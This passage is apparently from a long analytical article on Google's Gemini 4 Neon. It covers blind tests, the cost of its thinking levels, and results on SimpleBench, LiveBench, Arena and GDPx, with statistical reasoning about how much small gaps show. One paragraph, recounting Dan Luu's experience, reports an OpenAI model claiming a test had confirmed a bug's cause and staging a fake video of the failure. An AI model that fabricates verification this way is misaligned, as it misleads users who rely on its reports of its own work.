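Neon in Antigravity nevertheless came first on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. The ranking and the complaints can both be right, because the index measures how well agents finish prepared tasks, while subscribers also have to deal with outages, quotas and much longer jobs. NerdHeadz's *This Week in AI* (2026), a software agency's newsletter, reported that people who had used Neon endorsed it with reservations, and called it "Impressive on a Short Leash, Frustrating on a Long One". Theo's earlier criticism of Gemini models was similar. It is unclear how much of the frustration comes from Neon and how much from the harness.

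### Haynes's blind test

Most of these users knew which model they were using, so their expectations could have influenced their judgement. In *I Blind-Tested 3 Gemini Models On Real SEO Questions*, the search consultant Marie Haynes (2026) tried to avoid this by comparing answers from Neon, Hydrogen and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash without knowing which model had written each one. She used six questions about search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting websites to appear higher in search results, and Neon won on five of them.

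If the three models were equally good and each question had one winner, Neon would win five or more of the six questions about 1.8% of the time (13 ÷ 729), and the chance that any one of the three would do so is about 5%. Haynes therefore had fairly good reason to think that she preferred Neon's answers on questions of this kind. The strength of her preference is much less certain, because five wins in six are compatible with a long-run win rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

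The choice of models also limits what the result shows. Neon's tokens cost twice as much as Hydrogen's, so buyers would expect it to win, and the test did not include Carbon or any model from another company. A preferred answer may also be wrong, because Google keeps secret much of how its search engine ranks pages, and even an expert can't always tell whether confident advice about it is correct.

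Hiding the models' names doesn't remove every bias. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an analysis of blind votes in which speed mattered almost as much as ability, largely because people often voted before the answers were finished. A judge can avoid this problem by comparing only completed answers.

### How much a few trials can establish

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single result may be luck. A model that succeeds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of completing five jobs like Theo's with one attempt at each. Even five successes would not show whether the model fails rarely or almost half the time. This calculation also assumes that the jobs are a random sample of a developer's work, whereas reviewers tend to choose jobs that make an interesting video.

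The developer paddo (2026), in *Two Hours of Carbon*, used a more careful method for Google's larger model. He ran it repeatedly on fixes to his own production code, at the medium thinking level, and counted how many runs were clean. Carbon managed 17 of 20, one more than Argon. This combines realistic work with repetition, but 20 runs are still far too few to separate models this close. The number of runs each model needs is roughly

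n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true success rates. With this many runs, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 80% and 85%, the same as the scores of Argon and Carbon, n is about 900. Carbon took about 30 minutes per fix, so it would need some 450 hours of running time.

Usage limits also restrict how often individual testers can repeat a test. paddo ran four sessions at once on Google's $99.99 Ultra plan and used up his quota in about two hours. By then 13 runs had finished, and four more stopped partway through. Benchmark scores don't show how quickly a quota runs out, which could matter more to a working developer than one extra clean run.

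*See what 5 builders are making with Gemini 4 Neon* (Thompson, 2026), a post on Google's own blog, presents five projects, including a glowing 3D Earth and an interactive black hole. Google chose the projects and had no reason to show failures, so they show what Neon can produce at its best but not how often it does so.

Even a careful user can misjudge a result that looks right. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu recalls asking an OpenAI model to find the code change that introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the model named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for proof, and the model produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. But the model had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment, which Luu discovered only when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand.

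## Whether the xhigh thinking level is worth its cost

Neon ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the xhigh level, but xhigh is poor value for most work. At the default high level, Neon scored about one point lower on the index, cost at least about 40% less per task, and did no worse on a test of reading long documents. Xhigh is mainly worth its cost for jobs where a failure is expensive and hard to notice.

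### What a higher level changes

A higher thinking level uses more reasoning tokens, and users pay for these even if they never see them, as Dartmouth's *How do I set the degree of "reasoning" when using REASONING models?* warns. On Neon, 10,000 more reasoning tokens cost 15 cents and take about a minute and a half to generate.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost*, reports a wait of about 56.5 seconds for the first token at xhigh, without saying who measured it or with what prompt. That delay hardly matters in a 20-minute agent job, but it probably rules out xhigh for chat or for a program that has to respond while a customer waits. Voss recommends high as the default for most uses.

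### Holter's chart and Copes's advice

Adam Holter posted a chart on X on 22 November, according to the post's ID, that plots all four of Neon's thinking levels against cost. The next day, Copes cited the chart, the reasoning test SimpleBench and Theo's review, and concluded that high is "almost always better" than xhigh. SimpleBench lists only one entry for Neon, so it can't show how the levels compare, and Copes's conclusion depends mainly on Holter's chart and Theo's experience. Artificial Analysis also tested Neon at more than one level, and its figures support the same conclusion.

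### What one more index point costs

According to Artificial Analysis, Neon at the high thinking level matched Carbon's index score at less than half of Carbon's standard cost of $7.76 per task, which puts Neon's cost at high below $3.88 per task.

| Model and level | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neon (high) | 60 | under $3.88 |
| Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $6.44 |
| Carbon (high), standard price | 60 | $7.76 |
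| Carbon (high), November discount | 60 | about $3.88 |

Moving from high to xhigh raised the cost per task by at least $2.56, or 66%, and the index score by one point. Because the scores are rounded, the unrounded gain could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. The gain is also small enough to be due to chance, as is xhigh's one-point lead over Carbon.

The last row of the table assumes that halving the token prices halves the cost of a task. This held for Argon, which cost $1.99 per task with its launch discount and $3.98 without it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). If it also held for Carbon, Neon at high was slightly cheaper than Carbon even in November, when Neon's tokens cost 50% more. The warning that Neon was the more expensive model that month applies to xhigh, at least on these tasks.

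### Google's smaller figure for the saving

Google claimed a smaller saving at high than Artificial Analysis found. It said that Neon cost 32% less per task than Carbon, while Artificial Analysis's figure, based on Carbon's standard price, implies a saving of more than 50%. Neither AiSeek's digest nor Free Press Journal's report gives the Carbon price behind Google's figure. Each possible price implies a different saving in tokens, assuming the same mix of input and output:

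| Source and Carbon price | Tokens Neon saved | Saving at Carbon's standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Google, if it used the standard price | about 9% | 32% |
| Google, if it used the discounted price | about 55% | 66% |
| Artificial Analysis, standard price | more than 33% | more than 50% |

Google probably used the standard price. A saving of 66% would mean that Neon cost about a third as much as Carbon, and Artificial Analysis presumably found a smaller saving, since it wrote only "less than half". If Google did use the standard price, the two figures differ because Neon needed almost as many tokens as Carbon on Google's tasks but far fewer on Artificial Analysis's. However, Google's use of the standard price is less certain than the price list alone suggests, because Artificial Analysis's result shows that Neon can save a large share of Carbon's tokens.

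Whichever price Google used, its launch post combined the third-place ranking of the xhigh level with the 32% saving of the high level, and customers have to choose between the two. Xhigh saved 17% by Artificial Analysis's measurements, while high only tied with Carbon.

### The lower score on GDP.pdf

On GDP.pdf, a document test from the data company Surge AI, Neon scored about the same at medium and high but lower at xhigh. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* lists scores of 32.8% at medium, 33.4% at high and 28.0% at xhigh. The xhigh score was slightly below Carbon's 28.4%.

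All-or-nothing scoring makes small differences look large, because an answer must meet every criterion to get credit, and the 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. In one published example, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria on a question about a group of inherited disorders but got no credit because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype. If every task had the average number of criteria and Neon met each one independently, its success rate per criterion would be about 91.8% at high and 90.5% at xhigh. That difference of about 1.3 percentage points would be enough to produce the whole gap in scores between the two levels.

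The gap could still be chance. Artificial Analysis has each model attempt every task five times, so each score comes from 500 attempts, and Neon succeeded in 167 of them at high and 140 at xhigh. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be:

standard error of the gap = √(0.334 × 0.666 ÷ 500 + 0.280 × 0.720 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

The gap of 5.4 points is 1.85 times this error. Two equally good levels would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

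The attempts are not independent, because each task was attempted five times. If Artificial Analysis repeated the test on the same 100 documents, the error would probably be smaller than 2.9 points, since a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. On a new set of documents, the error could be larger, because some kinds of document may suit one level better than the other.

The drop on GDP.pdf may also be chance, since the index has nine tests and this one stands out because its result was surprising. If xhigh were exactly as good as high on all nine, and each test were equally noisy, there would be about a 25% chance of a drop this large on at least one of them. But the score at medium makes it a little less likely that high was simply lucky, since medium and high together succeeded in 33.1% of 1,000 attempts. It is uncertain whether xhigh is worse at this kind of work.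 Still, these results would be unlikely if xhigh were even one point better, so there is little reason to pay for it when asking questions about long documents.

### Why longer reasoning can stop helping

Longer reasoning often brings diminishing returns. It can't improve results on tasks a model already solves, and the tasks it still fails tend to be ones where it lacks the knowledge or has misunderstood the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in 2026, took about 88 hours to complete Artificial Analysis's tests at high, 150 at xhigh and 270 at max. Each step up added about two index points, but going from xhigh to max took almost twice as many extra hours as going from high to xhigh.

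A model that writes more than another does not necessarily score higher, either. In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on an earlier version of the index, although Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000.

Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. For example, a model might be told that someone has an apple and an orange, and the probability that the apple is a particular variety, then be asked how many fruits there are. Claude models were more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant detail when they reasoned longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on hours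 of study, the sensible predictor, and more on less useful facts.

In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly prompted models to continue reasoning when they were about to stop. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the answers became more variable. Taking the most common answer from several separate attempts worked better than using the same total number of tokens on one long attempt.

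Something similar could have happened to Neon on GDP.pdf. Long documents contain much irrelevant detail, and a model that reasons for longer may add more of it to its answer, including the kind of extra item that lost Gemini 3.5 Flash its credit. But Gema's team chose tasks that would expose the problem, and Ghosal's team forced open models far weaker than Neon to keep reasoning past their natural stopping point, whereas Neon's levels are settings that Google built in and presumably tuned. Comparing Neon's failed answers at the two levels would be a better test. If distraction is the cause, more of the failures at xhigh should come from material the answer should have left out.

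### When xhigh pays for itself

GDP.pdf makes up 5% of the index, so xhigh's lower score on that test lowered its index score by about 0.27 points relative to high. Xhigh still finished one point ahead of high, so it must have gained about 1.3 index points across the other eight tests combined, allowing for rounding.

It is unclear which tests the gain came from. It may have come from coding, where Neon at xhigh beat Carbon, but Neon at high might have beaten Carbon there too. At launch, Google published scores for Neon at high on two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. If the xhigh scores had been much better, Google would have had a good reason to publish them instead, although it may have preferred to show the default level.

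For a buyer, xhigh is worth its extra cost when

value of one more success > extra cost per task ÷ increase in the success rate

If one index point means roughly one more success in 100 tasks, each extra success costs at least $2.56 ÷ 0.01 = $256. This is only a rough estimate, because the index also includes ratings and partial credit. At $100 an hour, $256 pays for about two and a half hours of a professional's time. A subtle bug in a payment system could easily cost more than that, while a failed draft of a routine report usually costs much less.

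The break-even point could be much lower for some kinds of work. If the whole 1.3-point gain came from FrontierCode, which carries 15% of the weight, xhigh would have scored about 8.5 percentage points higher on that test. An extra success would then cost about $30, assuming the same extra cost per task, and xhigh would be a good buy for many professional programmers. This is an extreme case, but a developer with a large bill has reason to try both levels on their own work before ruling out xhigh.

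When a program can check the result, rerunning failed tasks at high is probably better than using xhigh. Suppose Neon completes 60% of tasks at high, in line with its index score, and the developer reruns the other 40% once. If reruns cost the same as first attempts, the average cost would be $3.88 × 1.4 = $5.43 per task, about a dollar less than xhigh. Only one in 40 reruns would have to succeed to match xhigh's extra point. Failed tasks may be longer and more expensive than average, but this approach would still be cheaper than xhigh if reruns averaged less than $6.40 each.

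Trying a lower thinking level first and rerunning failures at xhigh works for code with good automatic tests. It doesn't work for a legal memo or a market analysis if nobody can easily tell that the first version is wrong. Xhigh therefore makes the most sense for that kind of work, provided a mistake would be expensive.

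## SimpleBench, LiveBench and head-to-head votes

Within a week of its release, Neon also placed second on SimpleBench (a test of everyday reasoning), first on LiveBench 2.0 (which mostly tests agents) and third in a public vote on text answers. It led LiveBench by 2.5 points, but the other gaps were very small. Neon finished about one question behind the leader on SimpleBench, and the voting sites would treat several models ranked near it as tied with it.

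### How SimpleBench works

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test on which ordinary people used to do far better than language models. A small team connected with the YouTube channel AI Explained runs it. According to its website, it has over 200 questions that test reasoning about where things are and what happens to them over time, understanding of how people behave, and the ability to handle trick wording.

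In one of the few published questions, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

The correct answer is zero, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg starts melting ice at once, so no cube is still whole a minute later. Two of the other five options come from simple arithmetic. An average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes, and subtracting the first nine leaves 11 for the third minute. A model trained on thousands of word problems about averages may do this arithmetic without considering the heat of the pan.

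The wrong options can be so tempting that a weak model does worse than chance. Random guessing would score about 17% if every question has six options, but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 10.7%.

The team gives every model the same prompt, with instructions to reason step by step and choose the most realistic answer. It runs the whole test five times on each model and reports the average. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but not the effect of which questions happen to be on the test.

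The human baseline is 83.7%, the average of nine people with no more than high-school knowledge of the subjects. Copes reports a best individual score of 95.4%. Nine people are too few to estimate the general public's score precisely, but enough to show that the questions can be answered without expertise.

### Second place by about one question

Copes extracted the following figures from SimpleBench's public data file. The Carbon and Argon prices are the discounted ones that applied until 30 November.

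| Rank | Model | Score | Output tokens per question | Output price, per million tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.9% | 537 | $40 | $5.15 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 94.4% | 2,385 | $15 | $7.99 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 92.6% | 7,456 | $10 | $16.21 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.7% | 520 | $10 | $1.23 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 91.7% | 2,861 | $7.50 | $4.71 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 575 | $20 | $2.74 |
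| 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 77.3% | 69 | $40 | $0.96 |

To judge these gaps, one needs to know how many questions there are, and "over 200" is vague. The costs allow a better estimate. Carbon and Argon had the same prices and presumably read the same questions as the same number of tokens, so the difference between their bills comes entirely from what they wrote:

questions ≈ ($16.21 − $1.23) ÷ [(7,456 − 520) × $10 ÷ 1,000,000] ≈ 216

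The same approach applied to Neon and Fable, allowing for their different input prices, gives about 219. Both estimates fit the official description.

One question is therefore worth a little under half a point, and Fable's lead over Neon is about one question. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of Neon's score is at most about √(0.944 × 0.056 ÷ 219), or 1.6 percentage points, which is three times Fable's lead.

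All the models answered the same questions, so they can be compared more closely. Neon missed the equivalent of about 12 questions, Carbon 16 and Opus 25. The comparison would favour Neon most if Carbon missed the same 12 questions and four others. Even then, two equally good models would differ by four questions, in either direction, about one time in eight. Neon's lead over Carbon, in third place, is therefore not secure, and its second place is even weaker evidence that it is worse than Fable.

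Neon's lead over Opus is firmer. The evidence for it is weakest if the two models missed entirely different questions, 25 for Opus and 12 for Neon. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would still happen about 5% of the time. In practice some questions are hard for both, and any overlap in the questions they missed strengthens the case that Neon is better at this kind of question.

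Astra placed 17th even though it came second on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on GDPx, a benchmark of very hard professional work. SimpleBench probably ran it with little or no reasoning, since Astra used only 69 tokens, or about 50 words, and its cost of 96 cents is about right for so few. If so, the 17-point gap between Neon and Astra mostly reflects their settings and is not good evidence that Astra is poor at common sense.

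### Why a run cost more on Neon than on Fable

Neon's output tokens cost $15 per million and Fable's cost $40, yet a run of SimpleBench cost 55% more on Neon. The cost of output for one question was:

Neon: 2,385 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.6 cents

Fable: 537 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.1 cents

Over about 219 questions, this comes to $7.83 for Neon's output and $4.70 for Fable's. Input accounts for the remaining 16 cents for Neon and 45 cents for Fable. At these prices, Neon's output costs less in total only if it is less than 2.7 times (40 ÷ 15) as long as Fable's, and here it was 4.4 times as long.

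Artificial Analysis found the opposite for coding agents, where Neon cost less than half as much as Fable. The input costs imply that a SimpleBench question is about 250 tokens long, so nearly all of the cost is for output, whereas most of the cost of running agents is for input. Copes points out that his short coding test followed the same pattern.

Argon looks like better value than Neon for short reasoning questions. It scored 2.7 points lower, but its run cost only $1.23. The same run would cost $2.46 now that Argon's discount has ended, which is still less than a third of Neon's cost. Carbon scored slightly lower than Neon, and its run would now cost about $32, four times as much as Neon's.

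### A test close to saturation

SimpleBench has become much less useful for separating the best models. When it was introduced, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest of the 13 models tested, with 41.7%, less than half the human baseline. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4%. A list of benchmark leaders in Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter shows Claude Fable 5 in first place in June 2026 with 81.9%, just below the baseline. In November 2026, at least six models were above the baseline, and the best model missed about 5% of the questions, down from about 18% in June.

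The top five models are now within 3.2 points of each other, or about seven questions. As scores approach 100%, errors in the test matter more. People can easily dispute the answers to trick questions because they depend on what the writer considers realistic, and even the best of the nine people missed almost 5%. Three or four debatable official answers could decide which of the top two models ranks first.

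The test is still useful for finding weak models and models running with too little reasoning. Neon's 94.4% is good evidence that it rarely gets this kind of trick question wrong. But Neon is only one point below the best human score, which leaves too little room to show whether Google's next model is better.

### LiveBench 2.0

Neon's clearest win came on LiveBench 2.0, a benchmark run by the software company Abacus AI. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Neon scored 87.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for second at 84.9%.

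LiveBench has seven suites, or groups of tasks. Five test agents on long tasks, coding, browser use, research and design. The other two are shorter sets of questions on reasoning and data analysis. LiveBench replaces questions with each release to keep them out of models' training data.

According to Faisal, the figures come from LiveBench data dated 6 November, 12 days before Google released Neon on 18 November. The earlier date is almost certainly that of the questions, because LiveBench has long labelled its question sets by date and added new models to the current set as they come out. The same table also includes Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November, and Hydrogen, generally available from 12 November. Anthropic and Google could both have given LiveBench early access, but that explanation is less simple. BenchLeader, a site that tracks benchmarks, read the table on 20 November, which left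 two days after Neon's release to test it.

This explanation also makes the score more credible. Google had probably finished or nearly finished training Neon by 6 November, so new questions from that date had little chance of entering the training data. This reasoning does not apply to any questions carried over from an older set.

Neon's lead of 2.5 points is large compared with the other gaps near the top. Only 1.6 points separated second place from seventh, where Carbon scored 83.3%. GPT-6.2 Sol was ninth at 80.3% and Hydrogen twelfth at 77%. Faisal doesn't give the number of tasks, so it's unclear how likely Neon's lead is to be luck. If each model had been tested on a separate random sample, a gap of 2.5 points would need about 1,500 tasks per model to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The models were tested on the same tasks, so fewer would be enough, but long agentic tasks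 are expensive and benchmarks of this kind often have only a few hundred.

Faisal also calls the result a clean sweep of the agentic tests, but his figures don't show that. He gives Neon's scores on only two of the five agentic suites. It led browser use with 95.6%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 93.3%, and tied with Fable for first place in research at 94.5%. If the seven suites count equally, an overall lead of 2.5 points amounts to 17.5 points across them. Since Neon and Fable tied on research, Neon must have beaten Fable by an average of almost three points on the other six. A buyer who needs a model only for design or coding would want to know whether that lead was even across the six suites or came mostly from one.

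LiveBench reports the cost per successful task, which includes spending on failed attempts. Neon cost $2.65, which was 73% less than Fable ($9.85) but 37% more than Astra ($1.94). If the overall scores are roughly the success rates, 100 attempted tasks would cost about $232 on Neon and $165 on Astra, and Neon would complete 2.5 more. Each extra success would cost about $27. That is a good price when the alternative is half an hour of a professional's time, but not for routine jobs that a program can run again.

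### The Vals Index and office automation

Google said at launch that Neon was second on the Vals Index, which combines results from several tests by the benchmarking company Vals AI. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* gives the top three scores as of two days before Neon's release: 71.31% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 70.45% for Carbon. If those scores hadn't changed by the launch, Neon must have scored between 70.85% and 71.31%.

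That range is less than half a point wide. Vals AI (2026) reported a margin of error of about one point on an index score for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. If the leaders' scores have the same margin, Neon, which placed second, could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

Older Vals scores can't be compared with November's, because the index seems to have changed during the autumn. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04% on 6 October, almost four points below its November score. A released model shouldn't improve that much by itself, so Vals probably changed the tests or the way it ran them. Argon led the October list with 68.90%, but the difference between that score and Neon's doesn't measure Google's progress over the six weeks.

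Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* covers a private test in which agents do a financial analyst's research tasks. On 19 November, Fable 5.2 led with 69.47%, followed by Neon with 68.56% and Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The ranking supports Google's description of Neon as a strong model for professional work, although each gap is less than one percentage point. According to AiSeek, Google also said that Neon led two other tests of professional work, Legal Research Bench and Tax Agent Bench.

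AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business apps. Google reported that Neon came first with 56.3%. If the score is a plain success rate, even the best model failed more than two fifths of the tasks. Artificial Analysis's version has 657 tasks, and on a test that long, a score near 56% has a standard error of about two points, so a lead smaller than that would be weak evidence of a real advantage. Zapier knows what businesses automate, which makes the tasks realistic, but its choice of tasks probably favours the kind of work its customers do.

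All of these tests measure ability, and a high score is no evidence that a model is safe. AiSeek lists a 76% score for Neon's cybersecurity version on the hard tier of AutoBaxBench, which also measures ability. Google's launch figures on refusals and made-up answers came from its own testing.

### Votes on Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, from which anyone can calculate how often one model should beat another:

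chance that voters prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese news portal, gives the overall list for 16 to 22 November:

| Place | Model | Elo rating | Chance of beating Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carbon (high) | 1527 | 52.0% |
| 2 | Argon (high) | 1520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Neon (high) | 1513 | n/a |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (max), from Meta | 1511 | 49.7% |
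| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1503 | 48.6% |

Voters would barely notice such differences. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from an even split would take about 2,400 direct votes between Carbon and Neon. 凤凰网 warns that models within the margin of error count as tied and that the ratings reflect what users like rather than ability.

The ratings also shift as votes accumulate. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives Neon and Muse Wonder the same score of 1512, with Neon ahead only because of its win rate. Argon had entered the list at 1525 and had since lost five points. Neon could easily drop from third place to fourth, behind Muse Wonder, without any change in either model.

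Google nevertheless held the top three places, a result that is harder to dismiss than a single high placement. The ranking differs from Artificial Analysis's, where Fable led and Argon was well behind Neon. Most Arena visitors ask for a single answer, so being able to work for 20 minutes without losing track helps a model little there.

The results of Arena's separate ranking for agents were closer to those of the other benchmarks. 杨 reports that Fable 5.2 ranked first there with a score of 1453, Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh. It is unclear whether that score is an Elo rating, since 凤凰网 describes the agent list as using percentages. Google's launch post claimed second place for steerability (how well an agent follows a user's directions), so Neon may have placed second both overall and on that measure.

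The two lists probably explain why Faisal wrote on 25 November that Anthropic still led the site where users vote. Anthropic led for agents but not for text.

杨 gives a median cost of $2.82 for a complete agent task on Neon. This is close to LiveBench's $2.65 per success and well below the $6.44 that Artificial Analysis measured at xhigh. The figures don't conflict, because the tasks differ and a few very long jobs raise an average more than a median.

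Arena's researcher Peter Gostev also compared Neon directly with Claude models on 20 November. The models were asked to build 3D scenes of Hagia Sophia and the White House, and a rooftop running game. According to 杨, Neon was faster and cheaper and gave more usable results, while its rivals made mistakes such as putting things in the wrong geographical position. A few demos can show a model's style, but they have the same weakness as other hands-on trials with one attempt per task.

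### How speed can win votes

A blind vote hides the models' names but not how fast they write. A blogger known as micjm did the analysis that O'Shei describes, modelling the win rates on the leaderboard of Agent Duel, another site with head-to-head votes. In that analysis, speed mattered almost as much as ability.

At the OpenRouter speeds used in the analysis, a 1,000-token answer would take about 8 seconds on Neon and 22 on Carbon. For the roughly 14 seconds in between, voters could compare a finished answer with an unfinished one, and an impatient voter might well choose the finished one.

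Just a few such voters can change a ranking. Suppose two models give equally good answers, 7% of voters always choose the one that finishes answering first, and the other 93% split evenly. The faster model wins 7% + 46.5% = 53.5% of the votes. That is a lead of about 24 Elo points, as large as the gap between first and seventh place on Arena's text list.

micjm used Neon's speed and estimated ability to project an Elo rating of 1,066 on Agent Duel, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 1,078. The Neon figure is a forecast, so it should not be presented as a rating measured from votes. Taken at face value, the 12-point gap means voters would choose Opus over Neon 51.7% of the time.

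The projection also depends on which speed measurements one uses. Neon was 1.9 times as fast as Carbon in Artificial Analysis's measurements and 2.8 times as fast on OpenRouter. If the advantage grows with the logarithm of the speed ratio, a common assumption for such effects, Neon's speed bonus over Carbon would be about a third smaller with Artificial Analysis's figures than with OpenRouter's.

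The size of the effect is also in doubt for a more basic reason. A leaderboard compares different models, and fast models may differ from slow ones in other ways that voters like, such as shorter or better-formatted answers. The estimated effect of speed may therefore include the effect of those differences. An experiment could settle this by showing voters the same model's answers at two speeds, or by showing nothing until both answers are complete.

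Formatting has distorted such votes before. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reports that an experimental Gemini model shared first place on the same arena in 2024 after more than 6,000 votes. Its position changed significantly once the site adjusted for features such as answer length and headings. The sites could adjust for speed in a similar way if they recorded how long each answer took.

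Neon's results are mixed evidence for a speed effect. It ranked above Carbon on Arena's agent list, which is consistent with one. But it ranked below Carbon on the text list, even though it writes about twice as fast. Either Carbon's answers are better by enough to make up for the delay, or Arena's text voters are more patient than Agent Duel's voters.

O'Shei notes that a fast model still saves noticeable time when an agent makes many calls in a row. This benefit is not evidence of reasoning ability, however. Testing whether Neon matches Opus 5.5 on difficult work requires giving both models the same tasks and checking the finished results against strict requirements.

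## SemiAnalysis's GDPx results and the charge that Neon is overrated

On 26 November, eight days after Neon's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published Neon's result on GDPx, the firm's benchmark of very hard professional work. Neon came sixth with 10.1%, about half the score of the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, and SemiAnalysis called it impressive but overrated. The gap to Astra is probably real, but Neon's score is too close to those of Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 to show that Neon is weaker than either. The charge that users overrate Neon depends partly on guesses about what those users do.

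### How GDPx works

SemiAnalysis, which studies computer chips and AI, launched GDPx on 1 November. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they wanted a general agent test hard enough to separate the best models. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, or fields of work. Each model attempts every task three times, and all domains count equally. The partners below are from the benchmark's website (SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*), and the leaders are from the launch article.

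| Domain | Partner companies | Leading model at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Quantitative trading | Third Moment | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | GPT-6 Astra |
| Biology | LatchBio | Gemini 4 Carbon |
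| Software engineering | Datacurve | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | Muse Wonder Full |
| Finance | Living Context | None (almost every model scored zero) |
| Law | Chakra | None (almost every model scored zero) |
| Alignment | Fleet | – |

Recursive self-improvement here means AI doing the research and engineering that improves AI. Alignment is research into making AI systems act as people intend.

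The partners supply expertise that a general testing firm lacks. Kan and colleagues point out that leading models already work close to the limits of human knowledge, so only a specialist can write a finance or cybersecurity task that is hard for the right reasons and that these models solve less than 20% of the time. A task can also be hard because its instructions are unclear or its marking scheme is wrong, and Kan and colleagues accuse many popular benchmarks of including unfair tasks.

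Some tasks use all-or-nothing grading, as GDP.pdf does, while others give partial credit. Finance and law tasks use all-or-nothing grading by default, which helps explain the scores of zero.

Low scores leave plenty of room for better models, but a task that every model fails gives as little information about how the models rank as one that every model passes. If finance and law are domains of average size, with about 19 tasks each, then about 37 tasks did almost nothing to separate the models at launch.

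The lead in each of the other domains is also uncertain. A model that scores 25% on 19 tasks has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so the ranking within a domain could easily change with a different set of tasks.

### Why SemiAnalysis chose these domains

Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors where a leading model earns back its high price, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. They mainly criticize GDPval, OpenAI's September 2025 test covering 44 occupations. They consider it a mistake to choose tasks by a sector's share of the economy or from an official list of occupations, because AI's effects are so uneven. Many jobs don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and a cheaper model will do.

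This reasoning suits a test of the most capable models, but it also affects Neon's rank. Google sells Neon as a cheaper way to do frequent, demanding work. GDPx mostly leaves out jobs that a cheaper model can do well enough, which are the ones where a buyer would have the least reason to pay for Astra or Fable.

The domains also lean towards the AI industry's own work. Chip design, hardware design, recursive self-improvement and alignment together make up more than a third of the score. AI companies have an obvious reason to train their models for such work, but this doesn't clearly put Google at a disadvantage, since it designs its own AI chips and does the same kinds of research.

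Equal weighting fits the revenue argument less well. Software engineering is probably a much larger market for agents than materials science, yet each counts for one eleventh of the score. SemiAnalysis describes Astra as bad at software engineering, so weighting by current revenue would probably reduce its lead. The forecast of where the first trillion dollars will come from may also be wrong, and a buyer in insurance can learn little from the ranking.

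Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests before GDPx existed. They expected progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but warned that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Scores as low as those on GDPx can also mislead buyers in the opposite direction, because a model that fails 90% of the tasks can still save a professional hours on the parts it gets right.

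### Which scores differ by more than chance

The 26 November results appeared in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026). The table combines that article's figures with the leading scores from early November.

| Model | GDPx score | Published |
|---|---|---|
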